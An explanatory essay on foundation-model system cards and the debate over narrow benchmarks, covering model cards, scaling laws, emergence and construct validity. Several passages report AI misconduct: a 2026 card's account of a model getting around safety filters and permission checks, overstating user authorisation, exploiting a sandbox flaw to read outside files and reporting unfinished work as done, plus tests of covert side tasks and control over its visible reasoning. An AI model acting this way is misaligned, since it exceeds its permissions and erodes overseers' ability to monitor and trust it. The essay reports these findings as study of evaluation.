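# Behaviour and social-impact reports for foundation models, and the case against narrow benchmarks

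## What foundation-model reports contain and how they came about

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and each can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. When a company releases such a model, it usually publishes a report on the model's abilities, behaviour, risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic call this report a system card, while Google uses the older name, model card.

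Most of a system card consists of evaluations, which are systematic tests of a model. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. Many evaluations are not benchmarks. For example, a developer might hire virologists to spend a week trying to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they got. This is not a benchmark because each virologist writes different prompts.

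It also matters whether a test measures capability or propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries or when someone prompts it well. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. A driving test measures capability, such as whether a person can park, merge and keep to the limit. It gives only a faint idea of propensity, such as how the same person drives when late for work with no examiner in the car. "Behaviour catalogue" is a convenient name for the part of a system card that lists many observed behaviours and how often each occurred, such as how often a model claimed to have finished a job that it had not finished. Most entries in a behaviour catalogue concern propensities.

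### From model cards to system cards

This kind of report began with much smaller models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, presented at a conference in January 2019), by Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a short standard document with each trained model. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives the length as a page or two. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine headings of the original template. Some cover basic facts, such as who made the model and what data were used to train and test it. "Intended use" states what the model is for, and "factors" lists the groups and conditions across which performance might differ. The developer then reports results for each group, including combinations such as age with sex, so that readers can see a high error rate for older women even when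 the average is good.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Because each model does a single job, a reader can compare its results with the stated use and judge whether it is good enough, which was the template's purpose. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* records a persistent worry that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect.

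In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a general-purpose language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest version at first, fearing that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The larger versions followed in stages over the rest of the year. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it had gone ahead because it had found little sign of misuse so far and had learned from beneficial uses and from research partners. A few months with little sign of misuse of the smaller versions is weak evidence about the largest one. The report still differed from a model card, because OpenAI was defending a decision to release and drew its evidence from what people had done with the model as well as from tests.

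With GPT-3, OpenAI moved its discussion of social questions into the technical paper itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, consists mostly of benchmark results, but a section near the end covers misuse, bias and energy. In one simple bias test, the researchers gave the model sentences about 388 occupations to continue. For 83% of the occupations, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. The researchers acknowledged that training had used far more computation than GPT-2's, but said that the trained model used little energy, roughly 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate a hundred pages of text.

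The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The report has more than 100 authors and 26 sections, grouped into four parts on capabilities, applications, technology and society. Its topics range from robotics and law to the models' economics and environmental impact. It warns repeatedly that if hundreds of products rest on the same few models, a flaw in one model passes into all the products built on it. The report calls this trend towards relying on a few models homogenisation.

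*Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, followed in December 2021. Rae, Borgeaud, Cai and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks and separately analysed toxic and biased output. They found that larger models were more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text. They also appended a model card under the headings Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. The intended-use heading fitted Gopher awkwardly, because the use listed, research on language models, rules out very little.

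OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) set the pattern for most later reports. Before release, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model. The card covers a dozen areas of concern, including invented facts, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, effects on jobs and users relying too much on the model. For many of these, it shows an answer from an early version of GPT-4 beside one from the launched version. OpenAI chose the word "system" because it wanted to describe the usage rules, access controls and monitoring around the model as well as the model itself. It disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, withholding the model's size, its architecture and the make-up of its training data, although the 2019 template had called for information about a model's origins as well as its behaviour.

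These documents belong to two genres. The Stanford report surveys a whole class of models, most of which did not yet exist when it was written. It can say that such models might entrench bias or concentrate economic power, but not whether a particular product does. A system card is a release report on one model. It contains measurements on which a decision depends, but it covers only what was chosen for testing, usually by the company selling the model. The GPT-2 report has elements of both genres, since it defends one release but spends many of its pages on how the whole field should publish.

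### A current card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of the current form. Anthropic has already replaced both models, announcing their successors on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer card keeps the same order of sections, judging by the section numbers that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

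The introduction takes three pages to describe the model and who tested it. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic therefore has to note which version it used for each test, since Mythos results mainly show what the underlying model can do, while Fable results show what an ordinary customer will encounter. A third, "helpful-only" version has no safeguards and is used for tests in which refusals would hide what the model knows. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The introduction spends about half a page on training, which used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A reference to a usage policy replaces the 2019 template's statement of intended use,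 and that policy mostly covers what customers may not do.

Section 2 assesses whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. It applies Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for the most extreme risks, which sets thresholds in words. For chemical and biological weapons, a model passes the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It passes the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-class specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

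The evidence behind those two verdicts includes benchmarks, expert ratings and a planning exercise. On virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Biologists who worked through attack scenarios with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which stands for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, teams of biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the teams of general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

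Anthropic has no formula for turning these numbers into a verdict. It argues that the model falls short of the higher threshold because of weaknesses its testers described: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfident figures, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Mowshowitz writes of the same section in the 5.2 card that such calls remain "a function of vibes", though he agrees with the biology verdict and thinks most decisions made this way have been good. He objects to another verdict, on whether the model can automate research. For 5.1, Anthropic justified its verdict on that question by saying that AI had not doubled the pace of its own progress in any sustained way, and that the model was nowhere near replacing the company's senior researchers. In Section 2, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk that the model itself acts against its overseers' wishes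 from "very low" to "low", after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The full argument is in a separate risk report, which covers all of the company's models together.

Section 3 covers how good the new models are at breaking into computers and whether the safeguards hold. The capability tests include finding and exploiting flaws in real software such as the Firefox browser. On Anthropic's own set of tests, the new models match or exceed everything it had released before. The section also covers the classifiers, the automatic filters that stop dangerous requests. Testers found no jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) that Anthropic rated critical. The filters also stop some harmless work, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than those on Claude Opus 5, another of Anthropic's recent models.

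Section 4 of the card covers how the model responds when someone asks for something harmful or is in trouble. It is the section closest to older safety testing, with scripted requests, both single and in longer conversations, and a count of bad answers. The topics are child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, elections, political even-handedness and social bias. The model seldom refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results.

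Section 5 covers agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It examines whether criminals can misuse an agent and whether outsiders can hijack it through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on one external test of prompt injection. The section also reports that the helpful-only version scored high enough on a simulated influence campaign to reach a company threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this finding as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the people to be persuaded were simulated.

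The alignment assessment in section 6 covers what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. It is the longest part of the card, at almost 50 pages, and holds most of its behaviour catalogue. Some of the evidence comes from real work inside Anthropic, where monitoring found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In every such case that Anthropic describes, the model was trying to complete the user's task. During outside testing, the model also used a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for a test, to read files beyond it. The rest of the evidence comes from staged tests, in which the model was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits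 or to report unfinished work as done.

At the end of section 6, Anthropic returns to capability and measures how well the model could evade oversight if it tried. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing a covert side task unnoticed. These results don't show that it does such things in ordinary use, but they matter for the rest of the section because the catalogue of propensities is only as reliable as the monitoring used to compile it. Anthropic takes the results as weak evidence that this model may be harder to monitor. The company also includes the model's own review of the assessment.

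Section 7, on model welfare, covers whether the model has interests of its own and how it is faring. Neither the 2019 template nor the GPT-4 card had a comparable section. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, tested which tasks it prefers, and looked for signs of distress in training and use. Anthropic reports that the model's outlook was mildly positive. The concern the model raised most often was that its answers might be positive only because training had made them so.

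The report's last 40 pages cover how well the model does the work people buy it for, with more than thirty benchmarks of programming, mathematics, office work, law, medicine and biology. The figures for rival models come mostly from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards.

Compared with the GPT-3 paper, the card shows some shifts in what developers count as an impact. Both documents cover bias and misuse, but the card covers misuse far more extensively. No heading in its long table of contents is about energy or jobs.

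OpenAI's cards cover many of the same topics, but the order varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, begins with refusals, jailbreaks, health, invented facts and alignment, and reaches the company's assessment of catastrophic risks only in its tenth section. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, that assessment comes near the front, and OpenAI had more to report in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding that both new models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. He remarks that much of the rest has to be in the card in case something goes wrong, and looks just as one would expect.

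Google has stayed closer to the original idea. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes the documents as "simple, structured overviews" and lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026. The stated purpose in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is to give essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. Google says it may revise a card after publication, for instance when it has new test results, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card opens with a change log. A figure quoted from either company's cards may therefore be out of date a month later.

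## The argument that narrow tests cannot describe a general system

The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers crop diseases, eating disorders, browser exploits and the model's own outlook. Developers go to such lengths because they assume that a handful of scores would leave out too much about a model that people can use for almost anything. Few of them spell out the argument behind that assumption, but it goes roughly like this:

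1. People can give a foundation model almost any task, including tasks its developer never thought of.
2. Nobody can reliably work out how a model will do on a particular task from its overall quality or from the results of smaller models.
3. A test score supports claims about tasks close to the test, and every step beyond them needs evidence of its own.
4. So a few narrow scores cannot describe what a model can do or tends to do.
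5. So developers should test for, and report on, a wide range of abilities, behaviours and effects.

Premises 1 to 3 are well enough supported to establish 4, although researchers have argued for years over part of premise 2. The step from 4 to 5 is much weaker, and some of the strongest advocates of 4 reject that step.

### Open-ended inputs and outputs

Premises 1 and 2 draw heavily on a paper from Anthropic (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* describes four features of large language models. A model's overall performance improves predictably as developers scale it up, but its performance on a specific task can jump without warning. It accepts open-ended inputs, so some of its abilities stay unknown until someone happens to ask for them. Its outputs are also open-ended, so even a familiar question can get an unexpected answer.

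Their example of open-ended inputs in practice is AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. Its makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any topic, so a product that looked like a game gave them access to more or less all of GPT-3.

The researchers' more troubling example was predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, a use they opposed. COMPAS is a risk-scoring program used for this in the American justice system, and reporters at ProPublica had found its scores inaccurate and racially biased. ProPublica's data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and recorded who reoffended. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants, in the same wording that an earlier study had used with human volunteers, and asked for a prediction. The largest model had 52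 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

The largest language model also showed racial bias, as COMPAS had. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. The language model's ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race, although the model wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups than COMPAS did.

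The experiment supports premise 1 well, because nobody had built these models to assess defendants, and a sensible list of tests for them is unlikely to have included that task. It doesn't show a sudden jump, since accuracy rose with model size. The researchers also knew to test for this, because the controversy over COMPAS was already famous. They warn that errors and measurement biases in the data make it a poor guide to what would happen in a real court.

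To illustrate open-ended outputs, the researchers asked an assistant of the same size to say something offensive. It listed offences that other AI systems had supposedly committed, got some of the details wrong, and gave misleading answers when they asked whether it was sure. The researchers also found, as DeepMind had with Gopher, that larger models produced more toxic text.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) explains why a developer cannot test everything. Tasks combine freely, so a user can ask for the solution to an equation in the form of a Latin poem. The number of tests needed for a given level of coverage therefore grows exponentially with the number of ways requests can differ. If requests differed in ten ways (language, subject, length, tone and so on) with ten options for each, there would be ten billion combinations, and an eleventh way would make it a hundred billion.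 This would matter less if a good answer to one request were reliable evidence of good answers to similar ones. It often is, but a jailbreak can turn a refusal into an answer by rewording the request.

### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Premise 2 starts from something that developers can predict very well. Training teaches a language model to predict text, and the model's "loss" measures how badly it does so. The most widely used formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it, is

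L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other letters, which are constants, from smaller training runs. They can then read off roughly what loss a much larger model will reach before anyone pays to train it. Ganguli and colleagues think this is a large part of why companies invest so heavily in scale.

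Nobody can tell from a low loss which tasks a model has learned, because each task is a tiny slice of all the text it might produce. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. Their best-known example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, versions of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would earn 25%, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. These models are now outdated, but the researchers had a general worry that a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly. From their own experience, they thought abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but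 were not especially rare.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave such abilities their usual name, "emergent". It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that many of these jumps were a "mirage". The review *Emergence* (2025) quotes their central claim that emergent abilities appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric". For example, suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if all three digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. A model that is right on 20% of digits then scores 0.8%, one that is right on 43% scores 8%, and one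 that is right on 93% scores 80%. These per-digit figures are inferred from GPT-3's total scores, not measured, but they show that a fairly steady improvement could have produced the famous jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises anyone who claims an emergent ability to replace right-or-wrong marking with a continuous score where possible, and to vary the prompts, before believing the jump.

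Some jumps seem to remain even with continuous measures. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), argued that critics had made some of the jumps vanish by using the wrong continuous measure. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the right option can rise steadily while the model gets no better at telling it from the wrong ones. With measures they considered suitable, they still saw abilities appear once the loss fell below a certain point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds modular arithmetic and some translation tasks to the cases that a change of metric doesn't explain. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

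A developer can decide what to test without settling that dispute, because forecasts of specific scores often fail even when scores don't jump suddenly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined one reason for this, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated closely with training computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

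Scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4% but also raises that of one wrong option from 1% to 5%. The probability of the right option, which scales predictably, has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong. The failure of a smoother scoring rule to restore predictability here is notable because Schaeffer was also the first author of the "mirage" paper.

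Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. The trend for a single task could also vary between experiments. On a common-sense quiz, scores followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same body of text. The experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

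Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) already reports accurate predictions for versions of Meta's Llama-2, based on their training computation and the amount of context in the prompt, though it covers only one family of models at two sizes. Averages over dozens of benchmarks also follow clearer trends than single tasks do, as the comparison with the weather would suggest.

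Premise 2 therefore does not depend on abilities appearing suddenly. But it supports broad testing less than it first seems to, because once a model exists, its developer can test its arithmetic directly. Failed forecasts are a reason to test each new model afresh instead of trusting results from smaller models in the same family. They are a reason to test widely only when combined with premise 1, because a surprise on a task goes unnoticed if nobody runs that task.

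### From an exam score to a claim about reasoning

Premise 3 concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning or trustworthiness, that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) contrasts it with a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as the share of questions answered correctly in a particular algebra textbook. The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search is little help. Developers have presented GPQA scores as a sign of "graduate-level reasoning".

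Suppose a model gets 80% on GPQA. The table lists increasingly broad claims that someone might base on that score. The right-hand column draws on Salaudeen and colleagues' assessment, which relied on the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

| Claim | What the claim needs | Evidence for GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model would score about 80% on new questions of this kind | Content validity: the questions cover the three sciences fairly. External validity: the result holds in other settings | Experts wrote the questions, but some topics may be missing, and there is no comparison with similar tests |
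| The model can answer advanced science questions in general | Criterion validity: the score agrees with an accepted measure or predicts later results | Experts do better than non-experts, which is a good sign, but there is no comparison with real graduate exams |
| The model reasons well about science | Construct validity: the test reflects the parts of reasoning, agrees with other tests of reasoning, and does not merely track memory | Unclear on all three points |
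| The model has a general ability to reason | The same, for reasoning of every kind | All the questions are about three sciences |
| A hospital can rely on the model for diagnosis | A link between scientific and medical reasoning. Consequential validity: acting on the score does more good than harm | The score alone establishes neither |

A failure in a lower row of the table does not invalidate the rows above it. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can be good evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another.

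If GPQA scores predicted how well models answer working chemists' questions, a chemical company could use the scores to judge models for that work without anyone settling what reasoning is. It would first need a study comparing GPQA scores with performance on those questions, and Salaudeen and colleagues complain that such studies are scarce.

Safety claims need the same support. An evaluator might accurately count how often a model gives harmful answers in a set of medical conversations. To conclude that the model is trustworthy, the evaluator must also show that the conversations cover the ways in which medical advice goes wrong, that the graders recognise harm as a doctor would, and that the model behaves the same way with real patients as in tests, which it may be able to distinguish from real use. Benchmark results can also have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks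 among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and the providers of those models have heavier duties.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", ranked models just as similarly as those with the same label. If the labels named distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. The result therefore weakens the case for reading a reasoning score as a measure of reasoning in particular. It also counts against premise 3, because if models' rankings on very different tests move together, one test may be better evidence about the others than the premise allows. This objection applies at most to the abilities that existing benchmarks cover, and relative rankings don't show whether the best model is good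 enough for a given job.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that even a plain percentage score depends on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Averaging right answers treats every question as equally informative and every mistake as random noise. Many school and university entrance tests instead use item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Under this theory, right answers to hard questions count for more.

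To show that the choice matters, Jo and Wilson scored the same answers from seven small open models in four ways. One model was equally accurate at sorting words into categories and at spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. Two other theories broke performance down into skills. The one that included "world knowledge" as a skill rated the models markedly higher on social reasoning, because their poor film recommendations could be attributed to not knowing enough about the world.

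Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the theories is correct. Simple averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of theory affects what a score means more than it affects the ranking. They point out that all these theories come from testing people, whose slips are plausibly random. A language model's errors often depend systematically on how a question is worded, and most benchmarks word each question only one way. Jo and Wilson propose a short "evaluation card" on which evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they ignored.

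Burden makes a related proposal. If a system solves 70% of some mazes, that score depends as much on the mazes as on the system. Reporting the largest maze that the system solves reliably would be more useful, because that figure should stay the same when someone else picks the mazes. But the evaluator then has to understand what makes a maze hard, and nobody has a similar account of difficulty for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

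### Whether more tests are the answer

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), the best-known attack on general benchmarks, rejects the idea that many scores can describe a general system where a few cannot. Its title comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to that museum because each is a finite and rather arbitrary collection presented as representing the whole world.

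"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" examines two benchmarks that dominated their fields, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet tests whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and one of its creators later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Nearly all its categories came from an English dictionary database that linguists had built for other purposes. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE was meant to measure general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The result was a small set of English tasks in which a model classifies sentences or pairs of sentences.

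Raji and colleagues raise three kinds of objection. The first is that the tasks are chosen arbitrarily. The second is missing context, because every dataset reflects a particular time, place and point of view, and a claim to generality hides this. The third is how people use the scores. Researchers chase small gains on the leaderboard, and companies use the results in marketing, as when Microsoft called a high score on SuperGLUE a milestone toward general AI. Averages are also hard to interpret because the accuracy people need depends on the task. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%.

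Raji and colleagues do not object to benchmarks as such. They praise the older practice of testing systems on tightly defined jobs such as speech recognition, where anyone can check whether the test resembles the work. But they argue that expanding a general benchmark cannot repair it, because its problem is not a lack of coverage. They recommend tests of well-defined tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, including audits for harm, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, close study of its errors, and separate results for different groups of people.

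The critique by Raji and colleagues also applies to modern system cards. Even a card with thirty capability benchmarks and a long catalogue of behaviours covers only a selection, shaped by what the company's policies require and which tests happened to exist. The criticism is partly answered because a card need not claim to be complete, and because much of a good card consists of methods that Raji and colleagues recommend, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. It applies in full when someone argues that a model is safe because its developer tested it for many things and found little wrong.

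In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that people who decide whether to deploy a model should abandon general measures. They criticise even HELM, a Stanford project that gathers many benchmarks and reports results separately for each kind of use, because each test still covers only a tiny part of what people might ask. Their example is Air Canada's customer-service chatbot, which promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline did not offer. A Canadian court held the airline to the promise. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, and they doubt that any general benchmark could have predicted the mistake.

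They argue that the airline could have caught it with a test built from its own rules. A second language model would play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or someone trying to get a discount, and a program would check each reply against the written policy. The test would generate new conversations every time, so no model could memorise it, and its result would support a clear claim about one job.

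This works well for Air Canada, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same model to airlines, hospitals and teenagers. Saxon and colleagues admit that the possible uses are innumerable and ask whether any collection of specific tests will ever be large enough to satisfy critics. Someone also has to decide what a bounded test should cover, and AI Dungeon's makers would presumably have tested for fantasy role-playing. Bounded tests can cover misuse too, since a developer can define a harm as precisely as a use. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons is a bounded claim about help for people with basic technical training, but it covers only a harm that somebody had already thought of.

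Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend the opposite position, that generality is the right thing to measure. They want evaluators to drop the idea of intelligence, which has no agreed definition, and they show that models' scores on supposed intelligence tests are a poor guide to which models people prefer. In its place they put average performance over tasks:

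E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, and Q is the distribution of tasks the model will face. The definition does not assume a fixed list of important tasks or a hidden quality that explains success.

To explain the difference, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares for all three games and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that fits all the games. The example makes generality look easier than it is, because the successful engineer has a complete list of the games.

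The same problem affects their mathematical argument for breadth. Dhar and colleagues show that testing on n tasks instead of one shrinks the error in estimating the average by a factor of about √n, so four times as many tasks would halve it. The proof requires the tasks to be independent draws from Q. Nobody knows Q for a foundation model, and developers use tests that already exist or that their policies require, rather than drawing them at random. A longer list of such tests makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate, much as a pollster learns little about a country by interviewing more people outside one football ground.

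An average is also a poor summary of danger, because a model that does well on 999 tasks and helps someone make a weapon on the thousandth still has a high average. Dhar and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that two models with equal averages can differ completely if one fails at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. They propose reporting how success falls as difficulty rises, but the tasks that matter most for safety aren't necessarily the hard ones.

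Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the model's purpose can be specified. An airline knows what it will use the model for, so it should prefer a test of its own rules to any number of general scores. The company that trained the model can't specify a purpose in this way and has to examine a wide range of behaviour, but it can still make a limited claim about each finding.

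Broad searches can also find problems that nobody had thought to define, which bounded tests cannot do. Ganguli and colleagues called for red-teaming and for tools that search across many prompts for new abilities, instead of relying on fixed sets of questions about known ones. Such a search needs only one success to show that a model can do something, not a representative sample of tasks. For example, Mythos 5.1 showed that it could use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it by doing so.

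A clean result is much harder to interpret. If a card reports tests of forty kinds of behaviour and no serious problem with any of them, it supports a claim about those forty under the test conditions. It supports a claim about an untested behaviour only if there is some reason to think the same cause governs them all, and a longer list of tests does not provide that reason.

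## What studies of benchmarks have found

A narrow benchmark can still be sound if its makers define what it should measure and check that it measures that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. It started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 by six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

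Most of the papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that does what someone asked for in plain English. About 43% took at least some of their questions from earlier benchmarks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Just over half (53%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and Bean and colleagues counted generously, accepting even an argument that the design captured what users want.

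Some of the faults are easy to miss. AIME is an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made of AIME questions is therefore a poor test of how well a model handles large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they want more justification for treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. Models did markedly worse when other researchers gave them new questions of the same kind, probably because the training data contained the original questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination.

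Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They found these publications by starting from Raji and colleagues' critique of general benchmarks and repeatedly following references and citations. They sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping groups. Some concern the tests themselves, such as biased or badly documented data, contamination, and noise that researchers mistake for progress. Others concern incentives, and here Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also object that most benchmarks test a model once, on text, although models increasingly handle images and sound and work alongside people and other software.

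This second review can't show how common these faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues searched for criticism of benchmarks and by default left out papers that introduce one. It is more useful as a list of things to check. The percentages from Bean and colleagues are better evidence of how common the faults are, since they cover every paper that met the criteria. But when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the papers come from conferences, the percentages also leave out tests that companies publish without peer review, which make up much of a modern system card. They also give a benchmark that nobody uses the same weight as one that every developer reports.

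Both reviews also depend on what people wrote about the tests. How much a paper discusses validity may not reflect how good its benchmark is. Finding out whether a benchmark misleads people requires examining the test itself, by writing new questions (as with GSM8K), comparing scores with results on real work, or checking the answer key.

### Saturation

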